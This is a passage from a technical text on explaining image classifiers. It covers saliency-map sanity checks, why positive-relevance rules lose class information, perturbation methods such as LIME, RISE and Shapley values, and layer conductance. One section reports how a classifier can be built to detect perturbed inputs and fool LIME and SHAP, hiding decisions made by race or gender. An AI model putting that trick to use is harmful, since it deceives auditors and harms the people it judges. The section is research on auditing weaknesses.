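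Not all recent work uses the standard composite. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) explains a convolutional network that predicts cell types from DNA. The paper applies the basic rule in the linear head and in every convolutional layer except the first, where a flat rule divides relevance evenly among a unit's inputs. It justifies the basic rule on the grounds that it conserves relevance fully and has no parameter to tune.

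The second half of that reason is a real advantage, because the results above depend so much on α, β, γ and ε. The first half holds only if the biases are zero or count as recipients of relevance. In a ReLU network, the basic rule also makes the relevance at the first layer's output equal to gradient times activation, which has the noise and saturation problems that z-plus and DeepLIFT were meant to avoid.

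## Do these explanations depend on the last layers?

An attribution map can add up exactly to the class score and still look the same whatever the last fully connected layer computes. We can test for this by replacing the last layer's trained weights with random numbers and leaving the other layers unchanged. The network still produces the same feature maps, but its ranking of the classes becomes meaningless, so a faithful explanation of the ranking should change too. If the map stays nearly the same, it can't explain why the network preferred "cat" to "truck".

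### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, extended this test to the whole network. They reset the last layer, then the last two, and so on down to the first, and compared the map with the original after each step. They also reset one layer at a time while keeping the rest. They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and small classifiers of digits and clothing, some with convolutional layers and some with only dense layers.

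They compared the maps in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from most to least important. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and equals 1 for identical images.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed clearly. Guided backpropagation failed. It sends the gradient backwards as usual but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. In the small network of the previous sections, whose score is $3h_1 - h_2$, it would keep the gradient of 3 at $h_1$ and replace the −1 at $h_2$ with zero. Deconvolution, which guided backpropagation builds on, also sets negative gradients to zero but ignores which units were active for the image.

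Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in this experiment's code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps unchanged even when the early layers were random. The main finding still held in their own runs, where the maps stayed the same when VGG-16's last dense layer was random.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input on Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the image. Adebayo and colleagues showed that multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its structure visible, especially when most pixels are zero, as in pictures of digits. The sign of each pixel's attribution becomes random, but a picture of absolute values hides that.

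Taking absolute values can hide even more. In the copy with flipped signs from the first section, every gradient of the "cat" logit is the exact negative of the original's. Gradient pictures usually show absolute values, so they look identical for the two networks, even though the networks rank the classes in opposite order. The plain gradient still passes the randomisation test.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the training labels instead of the weights. They trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. The paper compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without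 using a network.

### Why positive relevance loses the class

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in many more methods, including deep Taylor decomposition and most versions of LRP. They explained the failure mathematically for the z-plus rule, which passes on only positive shares. Excitation backpropagation, which has a different origin, also uses this rule.

Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs. The first unit passes ¾ of its relevance to the first input and ¼ to the second, while the second unit does the reverse. All the relevance for one class starts at the first unit, and all the relevance for another starts at the second. The table shows how each class's relevance is spread after several such layers.

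| Layers | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.563, 0.438 | 0.438, 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 |

The explanations start out as opposites but end up almost identical, because each layer passes on weighted averages of what it received, and repeated averaging removes the differences.

In general, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries and one column for each unit. We can picture the columns as arrows whose coordinates are all zero or positive. Multiplying by another such matrix produces new arrows that are positive mixtures of the old ones, so they lie inside the cone that the old arrows span, and the cone never widens. The proof shows that, under certain conditions, the largest angle between two columns shrinks to zero.

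When all the columns point in the same direction, the product has rank one, which means that it has the form $c\,\gamma^{T}$ for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. If $v$ is the relevance that the last layer sends back, the result is

$$c\,\gamma^{T}v = (\gamma^{T}v)\,c .$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the map is always a multiple of $c$, whatever the last layer does to $v$. Rescaling the map before display removes the size of that number and keeps only its sign.

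The theorem excludes matrices that, in the limit, have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Two columns without negative entries are at right angles only if no row is non-zero in both, which would mean that two units received their positive evidence from separate inputs. Any two units in VGG-16's first dense layer receive the same 25,088 activations, so they will almost certainly have some sources of positive evidence in common. Sixt and colleagues state that dense layers meet the theorem's conditions.

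Convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly. With 1×1 kernels, units at different positions share no inputs, so the columns converge separately at each position. Overlapping 3×3 kernels let relevance spread between neighbouring positions, so over many layers the columns also converge across the image.

The theorem describes an infinite chain of layers, but VGG-16 has only sixteen layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with VGG-16's layer widths. When the matrices had no negative entries, the columns became identical to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications. The columns also converged when the matrices had small negative entries.

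### Testing trained networks

They then tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers. The small network classified CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. All results came from 200 validation images. The experiments included three measurements.

One test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, VGG-16's z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

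Another experiment repeated the randomisation of weights from the last layer to the first. The methods fell into the same two groups, and some maps stayed close to the original even after several convolutional layers were random. Random weights sometimes flipped the sign of a whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted map and reported the higher of the two similarities.

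The third measurement, which Sixt and colleagues call cosine similarity convergence, is new and does not change the network's weights. They replaced the relevance at the final layer with random numbers, sent these backwards through the trained network, and repeated this with other random numbers. At every layer, they computed the cosine similarity of the resulting relevance vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They used five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths through each network.

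Every tested method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached a similarity of at least 0.99, though the alpha-beta LRP rule converged less on VGG-16 with α = 5 and β = 4. The maps from that setting were noisy, however, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50. The alpha-beta rule also converged with the usual values of α = 2 and β = 1. For z-plus, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the small network.

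The basic rule escapes because it keeps negative contributions, so the argument about the cone does not apply.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other during the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues modified DeepLIFT to remove this exchange, which left two independent chains. The theory predicts that both chains should converge, and in the modified version they did. This is good evidence that the lack of interaction between the signs causes the problem, because the modification changed little else about the method.

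The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation and deconvolution, because their backward passes are not linear. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work indicating that guided backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image. Their argument for PatternAttribution, a method that estimates each unit's signal from data, is partly empirical and rests on one set of estimated patterns.

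Few people noticed that so many methods ignore the last layers. One reason, which Sixt and colleagues point out, is that nobody knows the correct explanation, so it is easy to blame a strange map on the network. Also, most images in the usual test sets contain one object, and a map that highlights this object looks right for the correct class. People see the problem only if they also compute the map for another class.

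### Composite and contrastive rules

The composite version of LRP described in the previous section uses the basic rule in the dense layers and a converging rule below them. On VGG-16, this keeps cosine similarity from rising in the dense layers, so the relevance that reaches the last feature maps still depends on the class. Convergence begins in the convolutional layers. The dense layers can therefore still brighten or darken regions of the relevance map, and when Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights, the map changed mostly in local brightness.

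ResNet-50 loses this advantage too. Because of global average pooling, its head can only change how much each feature map counts, and mixing in the layers below then removes these differences. The last feature maps have only 7×7 cells, so a few successive 3×3 kernels connect most of the grid, much as a dense layer would. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite does not prevent convergence across the whole image in this network.

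Contrastive methods compare classes instead. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* makes one z-plus map for the chosen class and one for all other classes together. It scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive values. The result depends on the class, but each of the two maps has still converged.

In the two-unit example, the first class's relevance after ten layers is 0.5005 on one unit and 0.4995 on the other. Subtracting the other class's relevance leaves about +0.001 and −0.001. Software then rescales the difference, so one thousandth of the relevance fills the full brightness range. The difference may contain real information about the class, but the picture doesn't show how small it is.

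Contrastive excitation backpropagation changes the propagation rule only at the last dense layer. There it divides the relevance among the inputs that support the class, then subtracts a second division among those that count against it. In the toy classifier, fur gets +1 and wheels −1 for "cat", with the signs reversed for "truck". This distinguishes the classes but hides that fur contributed 2.0 to the cat logit and wheels only −0.5. The layers below still pass on only positive shares. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again if the head has several dense layers.

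### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should react when the weights change. They object to ranking methods by how strongly it reacts. One reason is that noise improves the result. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random picture each time would therefore look almost perfectly sensitive. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration illustrates this, since two random masks had an average SSIM of 0.0002.

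The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and gradient methods benefit from this flaw. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients even noisier. In its experiments, the explanations from DeepLIFT and from methods that leave the gradient unmodified changed after randomisation.

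Another objection is that randomising the last layers should not completely change a faithful map, because the lower layers stay the same. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, that patch can't affect the score, whatever the later weights are. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 unchanged up to its twelfth layer and randomised the rest. In their LRP maps, the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stayed relevant, while the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant.

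Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of inputs is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and its sum under random weights is positive. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weaker group's sum exceeds it only about 3% of the time. We can see the consequence in CAM, which is exact for a head like ResNet-50's. If we draw the last layer's weights at random with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the map's value in cell $(u,v)$ also has mean zero, and its standard deviation is

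$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_k A_k(u,v)^2}.$$

Cells with strong activations therefore tend to keep large absolute values. Some similarity is correct here, particularly if we ignore the signs.

Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation wouldn't be expected to change much. This objection doesn't apply to the test of the last dense layer, because no connection skips it.

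The result also depends on the task. Binder and colleagues cite work in which the choice of task made some methods appear to fail even though they did depend on the weights. In digit images, for example, gradient times input is zero across the black background whatever the weights are, so much of the similarity between two maps comes from the data.

In a separate experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder and colleagues replaced the most relevant patches with blurred copies and measured how fast the prediction deteriorated. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence that the randomisation test ranks methods badly. But this result is compatible with the randomisation test's results, because when a photograph has one main object, a map can highlight it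 without depending on the class, and blurring the object will lower the correct class's score.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, question whether maps for different classes should differ much. An image classifier detects all the important features whichever class it predicts, and only the final linear layer weighs them separately for each class. It is therefore unsurprising that the maps highlight similar locations. But in the toy classifier, fur counts for "cat" and against "truck", and a map that is the same for both classes omits this difference. Other methods did produce different maps for different classes on the same networks.

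The objections to random weights also matter less for two of Sixt and colleagues' three measurements. Comparing classes and sending back random relevance both leave the trained network unchanged, so the function being explained stays the same. Noise could still lower the similarity measured for a method in both tests. But noise does not explain why the other methods converge, whereas the theorem and the modified DeepLIFT do.

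### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image. This made gradient methods score worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation or z-plus. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounted for only a small part of it.

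Efficient MPRT makes no direct comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. A random network should yield a less informative explanation, so a faithful method should have a positive score.

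The two tests ranked ten methods very differently. The new test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the opposite of Adebayo and colleagues' result. A random picture usually scored lower than under the original test, as it should, but in some settings it still scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM or LRP's epsilon rule. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The new versions mostly scored higher than the original, but all three had averages between about 0.52 and 0.74.

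All the methods changed to some degree when the network became random, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that they all pass the basic test of depending on the weights. This doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because a z-plus map depends on the early layers and so changes once those are random, even if it ignores the entire head. The map would also change in tests that start randomizing from the first layer, which Binder and colleagues suggest as a possible alternative. Both revised tests avoid the problem of surviving activations but no longer isolate the last layers.

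Recent papers still use the original test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time, and found low correlations in all three cases after the first layer was randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its network from the top down, found that the maps changed, and took this as a sign that they highlight the regions the model uses.

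### What a pass or a failure means

That last inference goes too far. Passing the test shows that the randomised weights affect the map, but the map may still describe their effect wrongly. Grad-CAM passes, but it highlighted animals in the strip of the image that could not affect the masked VGG's scores. In the one-cell head from the section on class activation maps, the basic LRP rule gives +3 to an activation that lowered the score by 3. Changing the output weights would change that number, so the rule would pass despite giving the wrong sign.

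A map that keeps its bright regions after the last layer is randomized may be reacting correctly to features that are still strongly active. A more serious problem is when the trained network's maps for two different classes are practically identical, including their signs, because such maps can't explain why one class scored higher. They can still help locate features. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features are enough to predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence. A photograph with both a cat and a truck is harder because the user wants to know which features supported which class.

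## What can be learned by changing the input?

Perturbation methods change part of the input and run the classifier again to see how the score changes. For example, if a photograph shows both a cat and a truck, we can hide the truck's wheels to find out whether they lower the "cat" score. The new score comes from the whole network, so it includes the effect of every fully connected layer. Many papers call these methods black-box methods because they need only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

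The small network from the section on gradients, whose score is $3h_1 - h_2$, has only two features, so we can test every way of hiding them. We hide a feature by setting its activation to zero.

| Features kept | Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| first only | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| second only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

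### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and attributes to that part the resulting drop in the score. Suppose an input with two features scores 1, and the score becomes 0 when the first feature is hidden and 5 when the second is hidden. The first feature's attribution is then 1 − 0 = 1 and the second's is 1 − 5 = −4. Each correctly measures the effect of removing that feature alone, but they add up to −3, even though the full input scores 1 and an empty input scores 0.

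The mismatch comes from an interaction between the two features. Alone, the first adds 5 and the second adds 0, but together they add only 1, so the interaction contributes −4. Occlusion counts this −4 twice, once in each feature's score (5 − 4 = 1 and 0 − 4 = −4). Interactions can also cause occlusion to miss evidence. If either of two wheels is enough for a high truck score, hiding one wheel at a time doesn't change the score, so both wheels get zero.

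On photographs, the usual version slides a grey square across the image. For a comparison in *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64-pixel-wide square in steps of 8 pixels. The square has 21 positions in each direction on a 224 × 224 pixel image, so the method takes 441 forward passes, plus one for the original image.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many parts at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any kind of classifier. For an image, it first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It then greys out random sets of superpixels, records the class probability for each altered image, and looks for the weights $w_i$ that minimise

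$$\sum_m \pi(m)\Big(v(m) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i m_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(m) = e^{-D(m)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey, $v(m)$ is the classifier's output, and $D(m)$ is the distance from the original image. Samples closer to the original count more, and the width $\sigma$ controls how much more. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues selected a limited number of superpixels (ten in their image example) before fitting the final weights.

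The small network shows how much depends on $\sigma$. If all four rows of the table count equally, the best weights are each feature's average effect:

$$w_1 = \tfrac12\big[(5-0)+(1-0)\big] = 3,\qquad w_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(1-5)\big] = -2.$$

The fitted constant is 1, and the linear model misses each of the four scores by 1. If $D^2$ is the number of hidden features and $\sigma = 1$, the rows have weights of 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, and the attributions become 2.08 and −2.92. As $\sigma$ shrinks further, the attributions approach the occlusion values, 1 and −4, even though the network is the same in all three cases.

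*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, so each explanation requires 1,000 forward passes. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network. They also described a limit that more samples can't remove. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of visible and hidden superpixels will explain why.

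### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) does without superpixels and without a fitted model. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average score over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. With $N$ masks $M_n$, the estimate for pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v(M_n)\,M_n(\lambda).$$

Each RISE mask starts as a 7×7 grid of random zeros and ones. The method smoothly enlarges the grid to slightly more than the image size and crops it at a random offset, so the masks have soft edges in varying places. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

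In the small network, RISE gives the first feature (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and the second (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The order is right, but the second value is positive even though the second feature lowers the score. RISE values are average scores, not contributions, so they have to be compared with the average over all masks, which is 1.5 here. A pixel with no influence gets that average rather than zero. On the masked VGG from the section on class activation maps, RISE would give most of the disconnected bottom strip a uniform, positive value, whereas occlusion would correctly give zero to any patch inside the strip.

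### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. The members here are features or image regions. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set $S$ are visible. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

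The term in square brackets is the change in the score when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction in front gives every size of set the same total weight. With two features, both weights are ½:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(5-0)+\tfrac12(1-0) = 3,\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-5) = -2.$$

The values add up to 1, as completeness requires. They split the interaction of −4 equally (5 − 2 = 3 and 0 − 2 = −2) instead of counting it twice. In the example with two wheels, each wheel would get half the credit. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) states the classic result that only Shapley values satisfy four axioms together: completeness, equal treatment of interchangeable features, zero for features that never matter, and linearity. The equal split follows from these axioms, but a user who wants to know what would happen without the second feature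 still needs the −4.

SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values applied to a model's predictions. Computing them exactly for $d$ image regions requires scoring every possible set of regions, which takes $2^d$ forward passes. This is 16,384 passes for 14 regions and about $10^{15}$ for 50, so software has to estimate the values.

Shapley values are averages over all the orders in which the features can be added. Permutation sampling, the simplest estimator, uses a random sample of these orders. The attributions from a single order already have the right sum, so a correct sum doesn't mean that the estimate has converged. For 50 regions, each order requires up to 51 forward passes.

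Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model, but it requires the model to match the scores of the full and the empty input exactly. It weights a set with $\ell$ visible features by $1/\big[\ell(d-\ell)\binom{d}{\ell}\big]$. When fitted to all sets, this regression gives the exact Shapley values. In the small network, only the two single-feature rows are left to fit, and minimising $(5-\phi_1)^2 + (0-\phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$ gives 3 and −2. In practice, KernelSHAP fits a sample of the sets, and its accuracy depends on the size of the sample.

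### Faster estimates for images

A common method is to run each sampled set of features together with its complement, the features it leaves out. Fumagalli and colleagues proved why this helps. Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(S^c)$ between a set's value and its complement's. In the small network, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for both features against neither, and 5 − 0 = 5 for the first against the second. The first feature's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 5)/2 = 3, and the second's is (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

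The OddSHAP estimator models only this part of the function. On a vision transformer with 16 image patches and 1,705 evaluations, its mean squared error was about a ninth of permutation sampling's, though an existing method, RegressionMSR, did slightly better on this test.

Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, use the scores observed so far to choose which pair of sets to run next. Across 14 tasks, their method reached OddSHAP's accuracy with as little as half the evaluations. On one of these tasks, a ResNet-18 image classifier with 14 regions, it had the best average rank of seven estimators at every budget from 256 to 8,192 forward passes. With so few regions, though, 8,192 passes is already half the number needed for the exact answer. Choosing the sets also takes time, so the method saves time overall only if one evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or more. When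 an evaluation took a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner.

Finer divisions of the image remain expensive. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divided a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions and used 50,000 samples to explain EfficientNet-B0's prediction. Collecting 1,000 samples took about an hour, so at that rate the whole explanation took about 50 hours. (The paper estimated a matrix of values for pairs of regions, from which the Shapley values follow, and a sample probably involved many forward passes.)

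Other researchers reduce the number of sets by grouping regions into a tree. Owen values, a variant of Shapley values, use only sets that include or exclude each group in the other branches as a whole. With four regions in two pairs, this leaves 12 of the 16 sets, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of regions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives a computational complexity of roughly between $N^2$ and $N^3$ for $N$ features. *ShapBPT* (2026) builds the tree from the image, so that the groups follow its content. The attributions then depend on the tree as well as the classifier.

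The table lists the computation needed for one image. The same passes produce the scores for all classes, so a second map for "truck" requires no extra passes.

| Method | Setting | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square, steps of 8 | 442 |
| LIME | default, 50 superpixels | 1,000 |
| RISE | VGG-16 | 4,000 |
| RISE | ResNet-50 | 8,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 14 regions | 16,384 |
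| Permutation sampling | 50 regions, 100 orders | about 5,000 |

### How much depends on the regions

LIME draws random masks, so two runs on the same image can give different explanations. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues measured this disagreement in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026). They trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned documents into 16 types and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They repeated LIME with new random masks and computed the rank correlation between the runs, which is 1 if every run ranks the regions in the same order. They also computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's output that LIME's linear model reproduces.

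| Regions | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around the text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

Quickshift, the least stable of these, is LIME's default according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). Much of the difference in stability comes from the number of regions, since each region adds an unknown to the fit and a fit with more unknowns needs more samples. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, agreement fell from 0.875 to 0.615. A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. Even with the text boxes, the linear model left over 40% of the variation unexplained, which suggests interactions that no linear model can represent.

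The masks are also less local than LIME's name implies. Telnoff and colleagues gave each region an even chance of being hidden. With 50 regions, more than 99% of the masks hide between 15 and 35 of them, so very few of the images used in the fit are close to the original.

The choice of regions can change the conclusion. Many of the scanned documents carry an identification code that reveals their type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers use it. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, because the superpixels had merged the small code with its surroundings. Someone who used only SLIC would probably have missed the classifier's reliance on the code.

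Studies of other images have similar findings. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, varied the components of RISE-like methods and found that the segmentation mattered far more than the attribution formula, which most papers focus on. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can greatly alter LIME's superpixels, and lets users draw the regions by hand, which helps if they already suspect a particular region.

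### Classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP

Perturbation methods observe the classifier mostly on altered inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on real and altered data. It sends inputs that look real to a biased classifier, which decides by race or gender alone, and all others to a harmless classifier, which uses an unrelated feature.

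They tested the design on three datasets, covering 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature first in 100%, 100% and 91% of the test cases, respectively. SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first in 84%, 100% and 85% of them. When the harmless classifier used two features instead of one, the attack on SHAP succeeded less often, in 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities.

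The combined classifiers built to deceive LIME agreed with the biased classifier on all real test cases, but those built to deceive SHAP agreed on only 91%, 75% and 80% of them, because the detector misclassified some real cases as altered.

Slack and colleagues did not test images, but a network should be able to recognise grey superpixels at least as easily as altered rows in a table. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for a defence. A classifier that isn't designed to deceive has a milder form of the same problem, since nothing in its training determined how it should score half-grey photographs.

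### Changing the features that enter the head

Perturbation methods measure only how a network's output changes with its input. Like integrated gradients, they give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, so they can't show which hidden units contributed to a decision. As Ayyar and colleagues point out, these methods can reveal that a network relies on an odd region of the image but not which layers or filters are responsible.

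If we have access to the inside of the network, we can apply the same methods to the activations that enter the head. For VGG-16, we run the convolutional layers once, store the 7×7×512 activations, set some of them to zero and rerun only the head. Any change in the score then comes from how the head processes the altered activations. The small network's two inputs are features of this kind, so its Shapley values of 3 and −2 describe a head on its own. Ablation-CAM, from the section on class activation maps, applies occlusion to whole feature maps.

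Rerunning only the head also takes little compute. VGG-16's head has most of the network's weights but accounts for only about 0.8% of its multiplications, because the convolutional layers reuse their weights at every position. A thousand runs of the head take about as many multiplications as eight runs of the whole network. Zeroing each of the 512 maps in turn is therefore easy, although computing their exact Shapley values is still infeasible.

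These methods aren't needed to explain the logits of ResNet-50's head. The head is linear, so its features don't interact, and occlusion and Shapley values both give each pooled feature its weight times its activation. Features do interact in the probabilities, because of the softmax. In the toy classifier from the start, hiding the fur lowers the cat logit by 2.0 and hiding the wheels raises it by 0.5, a quarter as much. But hiding the fur lowers the probability of "cat" from 95% to 27%, while hiding the wheels only raises it from 95% to 98%. LIME and RISE normally use probabilities, so they can make evidence against a confident prediction look negligible.

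If we also record the hidden units' activations during the same runs, we can partly work out how each feature affects the score through those units. Shapley values are linear, so the first feature's Shapley value of 3 is three times its value for $h_1$ minus its value for $h_2$. Both of these are 1.5, from ½(2 + 1) and ½(1 + 2), so the feature contributes +4.5 through $h_1$ and −1.5 through $h_2$. This works only for the last hidden layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the units.

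The explanation leaves out everything that happened before the head. We can't tell from an attribution of 3 for a fur feature whether the cat or a carpet activated it, or even whether the feature responds to fur. Hiding patches of the photograph can show which of the two activated the feature, but one patch affects many feature maps at once, so the effects of hiding patches can't be added to the feature attributions in a single sum.

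## Which hidden units and concepts carry the decision?

Layer conductance can divide a feature's effect among the units of any layer, whereas the Shapley calculation at the end of the previous section could do so only for the last hidden layer.

### Layer conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined a unit's conductance as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through that unit. By the chain rule, the gradient at each point between the baseline and the input is a sum over the units of a hidden layer, and the conductance of unit $j$ keeps only that unit's term:

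$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (a_i - a_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial a_i}\,dt.$$

Without the sum over $i$, the formula gives the share of a single feature that passes through the unit. For the small network, whose score is $3h_1 - h_2 = 1$, and a baseline of zero, the shares are:

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | +6 | −4/3 | 14/3 |
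| Second feature | −3 | −2/3 | −11/3 |
| Total | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The row totals are the features' integrated gradients, and the column totals are the units' conductances. Each set adds up to the score, so conductance is complete in every layer.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over the features is unnecessary:

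$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt.$$

We only have to follow the unit's activation along the line and multiply each small change by the score's gradient at that point. In the last hidden layer this gradient is the output weight, so the conductance is the weight times the change in activation (3 × 1 and −1 × 2 above). We need the integral only for VGG-16's first dense layer. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), the calculation extends to sequences of units in several layers. For VGG-16's head, that would mean about 16.8 million pairs of hidden units for each class.

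### Deleting a unit

Ablation more directly measures a unit's effect by switching the unit off and recording how the score or the accuracy changes. In the last hidden layer, resetting a unit to its baseline activation lowers the logit by exactly the unit's conductance. In earlier layers, the drop in the logit can differ from the conductance because the deletion changes the activations of later units.

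Suppose two units in the first hidden layer, $p$ and $q$, both have an activation of 1. The second layer computes $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(p+q) = 2$ and $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1) = 1$, and the score is $s - r = 1$. If we delete $p$, $s$ falls to 1 and $r$ falls to 0, so the score is still 1. Deleting $q$ instead has the same effect. Ablating one unit at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, but deleting both reduces the score to 0. Conductance gives each unit 0.5 if both activations grow steadily from 0 to 1.

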